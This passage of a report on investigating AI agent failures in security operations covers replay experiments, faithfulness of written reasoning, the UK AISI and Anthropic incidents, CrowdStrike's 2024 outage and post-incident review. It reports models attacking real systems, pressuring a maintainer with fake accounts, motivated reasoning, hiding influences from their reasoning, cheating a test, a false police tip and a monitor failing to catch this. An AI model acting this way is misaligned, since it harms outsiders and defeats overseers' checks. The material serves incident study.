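| 02:07:33 | FS-07 goes offline and 212 sessions end | Isolation tool's log |
| 02:31 | Administrator reconnects FS-07 | Override entry, ticket |

Events can be hard to put in order because clocks on different systems may show different times. If the calendar's clock ran ten seconds fast, its log would record the refusal at 02:07:37, after the isolation. An investigator who used only that log could wrongly conclude that the agent had acted without trying to check first.

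The next step is to look for causes in each class. The agent's lack of permission to read the calendar is a contextual factor. A system factor might be a gap in the agent's standing instructions, which cover what to do when the calendar shows a migration but not when the calendar is unavailable. The cognitive error might be one of understanding, since the agent put the probability of ransomware at 85% as though it had checked the calendar and found no migration. Tsegai and colleagues found a similar weakness when GPT-4.1 treated empty search results as a sign that an alert was harmless.

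Several people could have prevented the outage. The calendar's owner could have given the agent access, and the team that wrote the instructions could have covered failed lookups. The head of the SOC could have required approval whenever a lookup fails, and the administrator could have warned the SOC about the migration. How much responsibility each bears depends on what they knew. If the SOC had asked for calendar access in February and the calendar's owner had refused, the owner would be more responsible, but the evidence would be in emails and tickets, not in the agent's logs. Kang and colleagues audited a similar scenario and assigned most of the responsibility to the organisation that deployed the agent, which is too broad to identify any of these people.

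These causes are still hypotheses. The agent lacked access to the calendar, but it might have isolated the server even if it had read about the migration. Ezell and colleagues likewise present their framework as a way to generate hypotheses, which investigators must then test.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

In some SOCs several agents share the work, so an investigator also has to find out which one went wrong and where. The log of a long case may run to hundreds of steps, so the investigator may be tempted to have a language model read it.

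Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether logs can explain an agent's failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time.

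Later methods identified the decisive step more often. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), West, Weng and colleagues used a model to predict whether a failed task would have succeeded if a suspected step had been corrected. The method found the decisive step in 47% of failures on one part of Who&When and 29% on the harder part, compared with 17% and 12% for the baseline. Both papers used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones would probably score higher. The papers tested general tasks, such as answering questions with web research, so neither result measures accuracy on security logs.

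A more basic problem is that the decisive step may not be in the log, and a better model would not fix that. In the FS-07 case, a model might correctly pick the agent's response to "access denied" as the earliest step the agent could have corrected. It could not pick the calendar owner's refusal in February, because no agent was involved. A SOC that relied on this method alone would keep finding fault with its agents and miss failures in its own management.

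### What written reasoning can and cannot show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators turn to this text to learn what led to an action. It can be very revealing. For example, Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat on a programming test by skipping part of it.

But the reasoning a model writes may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A" to new questions, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, this time putting hints in the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25%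 of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had attacked real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by honest mistake, because their reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

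One of the experiments behind this reversal tested Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of the incidents. Anthropic showed each tool response from the incident, without the preceding steps, to a fresh copy of the model. These copies were much more likely to read the responses as coming from a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Anthropic calls the pattern "biased reasoning".

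When questioned afterwards, Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements were more confident than its internal state. A SOC that rents a model through a vendor's interface usually cannot examine that activity.

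Biased reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads models' reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. An auditor of the file-server case should check the agent's explanation against the raw tool responses. An explanation such as "calendar unavailable, so probably no migration" would be useful evidence of a bad inference, but the failed lookup may have affected the agent's decision even if the agent never mentioned the calendar.

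### Replaying the case with one condition changed

Replay provides better evidence about causes. The investigator restores the agent's situation from just before the decision, changes one thing, lets the agent continue with simulated tools and records what it does. Repeating this many times shows how much the change affects the chance of failure.

For FS-07, the thing to change is the calendar's response. Suppose the investigator runs each version 50 times and gets one of two sets of results:

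| Calendar's response | Isolations if the agent uses the calendar | Isolations if the agent disregards it |
|---|---|---|
| "Access denied", as on the night | 30 | 30 |
| "Migration approved" | 2 | 28 |
| "No changes planned" | 31 | 31 |

In the middle column, the agent almost never isolates the server when told of the migration, so giving it access to the calendar would probably have prevented the outage. It also isolates the server about as often after a failed lookup as after a clean one, which supports the suspicion that it treats them alike. In the right-hand column, the calendar makes almost no difference, so a SOC that only gave the agent access to it would have the same outage at the next migration. Yet the log from the night of the incident could be identical in both cases.

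One rerun would prove little, because in these examples the agent isolates the server only 60% of the time under the original conditions. Even if a change had no effect, 40% of reruns would be harmless. Ten harmless reruns in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of that would be about 1 in 9,500 if the change had no effect.

In one of the incidents Anthropic studied, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it worked out that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the case from different points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. Someone who read only the log would have reason to think that the model makes mistakes but behaves well once it knows the facts. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked much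 less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Failures that look similar can therefore have different causes and need different repairs.

An incident can be replayed only if the SOC has saved the model version, the instructions and every tool response, and the vendor has kept the old model available. The simulated tools must also return believable answers to queries that the agent did not make during the incident. For instance, if the calendar is changed to show a migration, the ticketing system should contain the matching ticket.

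Even a perfect replay may not narrow the failure to one cause. Either access to the calendar or a rule requiring approval after a failed lookup might have prevented the outage. The experiment can show which changes would work, but the SOC still has to decide who should have made them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

The most detailed public example of replay comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability. The team found that the AI agents in the test had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting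 it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, so better barriers could have prevented the incident whatever the model did. The institute worked on those barriers separately. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a second inquiry into how the model's own behaviour had contributed.

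In the incident transcript, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If that mistake had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replay in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators produced such a summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits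 of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every rerun. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). The instruction helped a great deal but was not a dependable safeguard.

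The innocent explanation is hard to maintain given these results, because the model attacked even when its own answers showed that it had the relevant facts. The results also suggest that asking an agent about a hypothetical case before deployment is a weak test of how it will behave. A SOC agent might correctly answer that it should never isolate a server during a migration, then do so during a long investigation.

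Here too, the models' reasoning only partly explained their actions. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. When the investigators asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models gave some invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not, and Mythos 5 gave the most. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and doubt that a lack of ability explains it, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors.

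All the models in the replay except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

To see whether the original incident was a fluke, the investigators ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-5.5 never did, but the main reasons it gave for stopping were practical obstacles, not the limits of the task, so it might make the attempt if those obstacles disappeared.

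Replay may become less informative as models get better at recognising it. In 89% of the simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so the investigators left it out of the replay results. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. The researchers also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

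The cause of this behaviour in Mythos 5's training is still unknown. AISI suspects that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but it lacked the information to test this. Anthropic had that information when it investigated its own similar incidents, but it found no single root cause. It did find that adding training exercises aimed at good behaviour reduced biased reasoning. If the developer cannot trace a failure to its origin in training, a SOC using the developer's model has little chance of doing so. The SOC can still use replay to find which changes to the agent's information, instructions or permissions would prevent a repetition.

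### Records that nobody had examined

All these methods begin after someone has noticed a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to have been minimal.

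In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in the week of its October report. They then found it in their website's records, marked as spam. They criticised Anthropic for what they called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

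Anthropic and the police both had records of the tip, so Anthropic could later quote its exact words and the police could find it once they knew to look. The records also pointed to a simple cause in the model's instructions. These told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". Anyone who had read the transcript in July could have corrected the instructions the same day.

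A search of the logs can also miss incidents. To find attacks on real systems during its hacking tests, Anthropic first had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. They found three incidents, but the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and it included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious.

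Neither the AISI case nor Anthropic's involved a defensive system, so their rates of bad behaviour don't show how often a SOC's agent will fail. But a SOC could easily leave its logs unread too, so an attack that its agent wrongly dismissed may sit there for months, much as the false tip did.

A SOC can look for some causes before a failure. If the agent never had permission to read the change calendar, every earlier lookup would have ended in "access denied" as well. A weekly count of failed lookups would have revealed the problem before the migration began.

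## Whether post-incident review restores trust and prevents repetition

Once investigators know the likely causes of the FS-07 outage, the SOC wants its review to make analysts willing to use the agent again and to stop the agent from disconnecting the server at the next migration. The review can achieve one without the other. If the SOC gives the agent access to the change calendar but doesn't tell analysts, they may keep refusing sound requests. If managers reassure analysts but change nothing, analysts may approve requests that are as likely to be wrong as before.

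### Explanations that restore too much trust

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) showed how easily trust can return without any improvement in the system. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they were told why it might err. That explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

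A SOC that publishes the cause of an outage could restore trust in an agent that nobody has repaired. Whether this does harm depends on whether the explanation helps analysts spot the agent's mistakes. If analysts learn that the agent cannot read the change calendar, they know to check the calendar before they approve an isolation. Learning that it sometimes misreads unusual file activity gives them a reason to forgive it, but no way to tell which request is wrong.

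### Apologies, promises and repeated failures

Most of the newer experiments on repairing trust use robots. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having the Right Attitude*, had 100 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the person checked each serial number. On the third, sixth and ninth boxes, the robot made a mistake and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it, promised to do better or, for a control group, stayed silent.

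Esterwood (2023) reports in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* that the messages made a significant difference to trust only after the second mistake. The effect of promises depended most on how much people liked the idea of working with robots. With only about 20 people for each message, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

The robot was wrong 30% of the time regardless of what it said, so anyone who believed its promise to do better was mistaken. A message that fully restored the trust people had after two boxes without an error would probably have left them trusting the robot too much. Its explanation, "I see, that was the wrong serial number", only restated the error, so the experiment shows little about the effect of explaining what caused an error.

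*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) reports a larger experiment, which measured how trustworthy people thought the robot was after three mistakes. It had 240 participants, according to the University of Michigan. No message fully restored people's belief in the robot's ability or integrity, and denials worked worst. The researchers measured this only once, at the end, so the result cannot show whether an earlier repair worked temporarily. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that trust may not have had time to recover before the next mistake.

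*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) followed trust step by step through two tasks. In each, the robot succeeded, then failed, then apologised with a sad face:

| | Trust after success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Second task | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

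Trust began at 65.3 and ended at 61.0. The second apology may have worked less well because people had already heard one, but the tasks also differed and the gap is small. The scores also don't show how much trust would have recovered without an apology.

Evidence on whether apologies repair trust is mixed. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review found three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they had no effect and one in which they did harm. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews more recent research, in which specific explanations worked better than generic ones, and an explanation combined with an apology worked better still. A promise followed by another failure reduced trust more than saying nothing. Managers should therefore avoid telling analysts "it won't happen again" until they have tested the fix.

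Vendors may also be tempted to choose the explanation that people will like. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a lapse of integrity repaired it worst. On this evidence, a vendor whose agent isolated FS-07 would regain more trust by blaming the customer's calendar than by admitting that it had ignored earlier complaints. Both explanations might be true, but the ignored complaints would matter more to a customer deciding whether to keep the product.

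The research closest to language-model agents is on chatbots. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people broadly preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but disagreed about which apology was best when the chatbot had invented a fact. The experiment measured preferences and had no condition without an apology, so it provides little evidence about reliance. None of these experiments used security analysts, who work with the same agent for months and can see whether it has improved.

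### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's review of the outage it caused on 19 July 2024 shows what a detailed public review can contain. The company had sent out a faulty update to its Falcon sensor, the program that detects and blocks attacks on customers' machines. More than 8 million Windows systems crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). The update was configuration data, a set of patterns written by detection engineers, and the software followed it exactly, so the outage did not result from a decision by an AI agent.

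CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published 18 days later, traces the fault to February. That month, a new version of the sensor added a feature to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The file defining this feature listed 21 input fields for each pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm at first because the automated tests and the first patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never needed to read the missing value. A stress test also failed to reveal the problem.

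One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator approved it because the validator was also designed for 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor had a list of only 20 values, so when it looked for the 21st, it read memory beyond the end of the list. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine.

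CrowdStrike lists six findings and matches each to a change:

| What went wrong | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| No check compared the two numbers when engineers built the sensor | An automatic comparison | In use from 27 July |
| The sensor did not check that a value existed before reading it | A check on the length of the list, and a 21st value | Check added 25 July; release due by 9 August |
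| Tests always used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a specific match in every field | Done by 6 August |
| The validator assumed 21 values | Only wildcards in that field at first, then a fuller check | Fuller check due by 19 August |
| Not every new pattern went through a test in the software that would read it | A test for each new pattern | Done by 6 August |
| The update did not go out in stages | Release to successively larger groups, with more control for customers | In place by 6 August, with finer control to follow |

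The company says that the scenario "is now incapable of recurring". That is believable for this exact fault, because several separate checks would now have to fail for it to happen again. Only the last change offers much protection against faults nobody has thought of. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and the crashes had stopped the release there, about 80,000 machines would have failed instead of 8 million.

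The sixth finding, that each new pattern should go out in stages, is also the weakest part of the analysis. It doesn't explain why CrowdStrike had sent this kind of update without stages, or who had accepted the risk. The reason was probably speed, because the company designed these updates to respond quickly to new attacks. Each stage leaves customers in the later groups without the new protection for longer, so the company had to weigh speed against the risk of error, as a SOC does when it decides how much its agent may do unattended.

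### What CrowdStrike changed and whether customers stayed

Machines recovered quickly. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) apologises unreservedly and reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online by 29 July. Several of the promised changes were already in use when the analysis came out. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code and commissioned a review of its whole quality process. But the main public evidence for these changes is still CrowdStrike's own account.

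Most customers stayed. CrowdStrike told investors in November 2024 that its gross retention rate, the share of existing subscription revenue it kept before counting new sales, was 97%, less than half a percentage point below the previous quarter. This is better evidence of reliance than of trust, because replacing security software on thousands of machines is slow and expensive, and some customers were in the middle of long contracts. It also can't show whether the review persuaded anyone to stay.

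The Falcon sensor's earlier successful updates gave no evidence about a field that none of them used. Similarly, 300 clean isolations by an AI agent on ordinary nights give little evidence about how it will perform during a migration. A new model version or set of instructions could go first to a few test machines, then to some laptops, then to the servers. An agent with authority over a whole network could also cause a large outage without an attack, as the Falcon sensor did.

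The repair is harder to carry over to language models. A programmer can make it impossible for software to read past the end of a list, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will never mistake a migration for ransomware. Similarly, telling Mythos 5 not to attack did not always stop it. A SOC can usually establish only that a mistake has become rarer, unless it removes the permission that the mistake requires.

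### Interviews and near misses

A review is useful only if people say what they knew and did. In a blameless review, interviewers assume that people had reasons for their actions, try to learn those reasons and do not punish honest mistakes. This protection does not cover sabotage or deliberate concealment.

In the FS-07 case, suppose the calendar's owner refused the SOC's February request for access. If she expects punishment, she may say only that the request was incomplete. In a blameless interview, she might explain that the calendar also contains staff medical appointments and that she could not share only part of it. The SOC could then ask for a separate feed with only server names and times. Ordering her to grant access would have exposed the appointments to the agent and its logs.

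The review should also cover near misses, which are mistakes that did no harm because someone caught them or by luck. If analysts refuse nine out of ten wrong requests, the SOC has nine near misses to learn from for every wrong isolation. For example, an analyst might have refused to disconnect a server in May because they happened to know it was being migrated. If the analyst had recorded that reason in one line, the SOC could have discovered the missing calendar access before the FS-07 outage.

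If near-miss reports rise from 5 a month to 20 after the SOC makes reporting easier, the agent has not necessarily got worse. If a manager treats the rise as a failure, staff will soon report fewer near misses.

### Actions that somebody can check

"Improve communication about migrations" is a common sort of recommendation, and nobody can tell when it is finished. An action needs one owner, a date and a way to check the result. For FS-07, the list might look like this:

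| Action | Owner | Due | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a feed of planned changes | Calendar's owner | 3 days | The agent can find next week's migrations |
| Tell the agent to ask for approval when a lookup fails | SOC engineer | 1 week | It does so in replays of the incident |
| Alert staff when lookups keep failing | SOC engineer | 2 weeks | Blocking the feed sets off the alert |
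| Register every migration in advance | Head of IT operations | 1 month | A sample of 20 migrations all appear in the feed |

CrowdStrike's analysis gives dates for many of its changes but does not name the people or teams responsible. That is understandable in a public document, provided an internal version names them.

Each failure should also become a regression test that the SOC reruns whenever the agent, its instructions or its tools change. If the repaired agent leaves the server connected in 50 replays out of 50, its error rate in that situation is probably below 6%. With 20 migrations a year, that could still mean more than one wrong isolation a year. If it passes 300 replays out of 300, the rate is probably below 1%, which would mean at most about one wrong isolation every five years.

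Fifty replays of one incident are still a narrow test. The SOC should vary the server, the number of files, the migration tool and the wording of the calendar entry between replays. It should also add tests with real ransomware, some of them during a migration, so that an agent cannot pass by never isolating anything.

Until the agent passes, the SOC can reduce its authority, as Kang and colleagues recommend after a failed rollback rehearsal. Requiring approval for a month costs about 83,000 dollars on average, using the earlier figures for ordinary servers (two attacks a year, each doing 500,000 dollars of extra damage during the wait). If each wrong isolation costs 20,000 dollars, requiring approval is worthwhile only if it prevents more than four wrong isolations a month.

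A narrower restriction would take less effort. Administrators could send the SOC a list of planned migrations by hand, and the agent could ask for approval only on those servers during those hours. The restriction also needs a written end condition. Otherwise the agent may get its authority back because the queue has grown long, or never get it back because nobody wants to make the decision.

### Whether reviews reduce repetition

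There seems to be no direct evidence that post-incident reviews prevent repeated failures in a SOC. The nearest evidence concerns human performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from medicine, the military and other fields, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% compared with control groups. That supports holding structured reviews. But the result is about the performance of people and teams, and a SOC also has to change its software, which a debrief alone does not do.

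A SOC can easily misread its own figures. Suppose its agent made four wrong isolations in the year before a review and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had not changed, five mistakes would still split at least this favourably about 19% of the time. Managers also tend to order reviews after unusually bad periods, so the next period would probably have been better anyway. There may also have been fewer migrations, and so fewer occasions for mistakes.

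Replaying saved incidents gives a faster and fairer comparison. If the old version fails 30 of 50 replays and the new one fails 1, the repair has worked on those cases. Replays cannot show whether the review made other failures less likely. That requires looking for the same weakness elsewhere. CrowdStrike did some of this when it checked its other pattern types and found none with the wrong number of inputs.

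The general lesson is much harder to apply than the specific repair. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary review of the worldwide failure of its email service in November 2026. A fix released in July contained a defect that caused an outage only when traffic surged while nearly 14% of capacity was already offline. Load tests had missed it, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. The code was unrelated to CrowdStrike's, but in both cases a fault stayed hidden for months because the tests did not reproduce the conditions that triggered it.

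### Internal review and independent investigation

The organisation that suffered or caused a failure can usually investigate it fastest. CrowdStrike's engineers had the code, the crash records and the power to change the product, and they developed the first patch on the day of the outage. An outsider would first have needed time to understand the system.

A company has reasons to describe its failures narrowly. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) argues that explanations from the organisations behind the November outages may be accurate but deserve scepticism. In the same week as Microsoft's failure, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. The FAA is investigating with L3Harris, the contractor that was installing a router at one of the two sites the agency has linked to the problem. L3Harris knows the equipment well but also has a stake in the findings.

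Those affected by an incident may also learn of it late. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. The prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

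Aviation is the usual alternative model for post-incident review. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It issues recommendations and has no power to punish. For less serious events, NASA runs a confidential reporting system and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that crew members promptly report, although this does not cover accidents or crimes.

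The United States had a cyber equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which Rosenzweig says was modelled on the NTSB. Its first members joined in February 2022, and the board completed three reviews, on the Log4j software flaw, the Lapsus$ hacking group and a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The Microsoft review blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company, a finding few companies would publish about themselves.

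The board has had no members since January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them during an investigation into Chinese hacking of telephone networks. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's promise, in the dismissal memo, to end "the misuse of resources". Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return that May. In November 2026 Hanson found that the department had still not announced new members, and that no federal agency had published an account examining that month's outages together.

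Reviving the board in its old form would leave several weaknesses in place. It could not compel anyone to testify, and it could review only incidents assigned by the president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA. It never examined an accidental outage, although its charter may have allowed it to. The Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee objected that it had no way to prevent conflicts of interest.

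Two bills in Congress would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would create a five-member board with the power to subpoena witnesses and no more than three members from one party. It would investigate hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. The bipartisan ROOT CAUSE Act, from 17 November, would set up a board within CISA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that lawmakers are also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Both bills are in committee and will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January.

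Markey's bill is about agents that break into systems, so it probably would not cover a defensive agent that made an honest mistake, such as disconnecting a hospital's records server. The ROOT CAUSE Act may be broader, since its title refers to finding root causes and preventing similar incidents. Neither board would investigate an incident that affected only one company's file server.

For an outage like FS-07, a SOC could have its own engineers investigate and ask someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor or a major customer, to check their findings. The outsider should have access to the original logs and be able to ask why an explanation was rejected. Preparing for outside review can itself uncover missed evidence, as when Anthropic's staff came across the overlooked transcripts while gathering material for METR.

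### Candour and liability

People speak more freely when their words cannot be used against them, so interviews will be less useful if all of them can end up in court. But the customers who lost a day's work may be entitled to compensation, and a manager who ignored repeated warnings should perhaps lose the job. If no interview can be used in court, the organisation that caused the damage may avoid paying for it.

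Legal risk already appears to reduce learning from cyber-attacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed people across the industry and found that lawyers often direct breach investigations so that the findings stay confidential in court. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers may tell investigators to make no recommendations, limit who sees the conclusions or even ask for no written report. This improves the company's legal position but leaves it with less information about how to prevent the next breach.

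American air-accident law handles the conflict by separating facts from conclusions. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the NTSB's findings about the cause of an accident, but they can use much of the factual material its investigators collect. Markey's bill takes a related approach, with a board that would work separately from regulators' enforcement and would not assign legal fault or liability.

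A SOC could copy the division on a smaller scale. One team would use logs, interviews and replays to decide what to change, and would not share its interview notes with managers who decide on discipline. A separate process would determine responsibility from logs, contracts and approval records, perhaps using the due-care tests from Kang and colleagues. A court might not respect this arrangement, so the SOC should take legal advice before telling staff that their interviews are confidential.

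Tamper-evident logs make the division easier because investigators can use them to establish much of what happened without a confession. Protecting witnesses matters most for facts that no log contains, such as an engineer's decision over the phone to skip a test.
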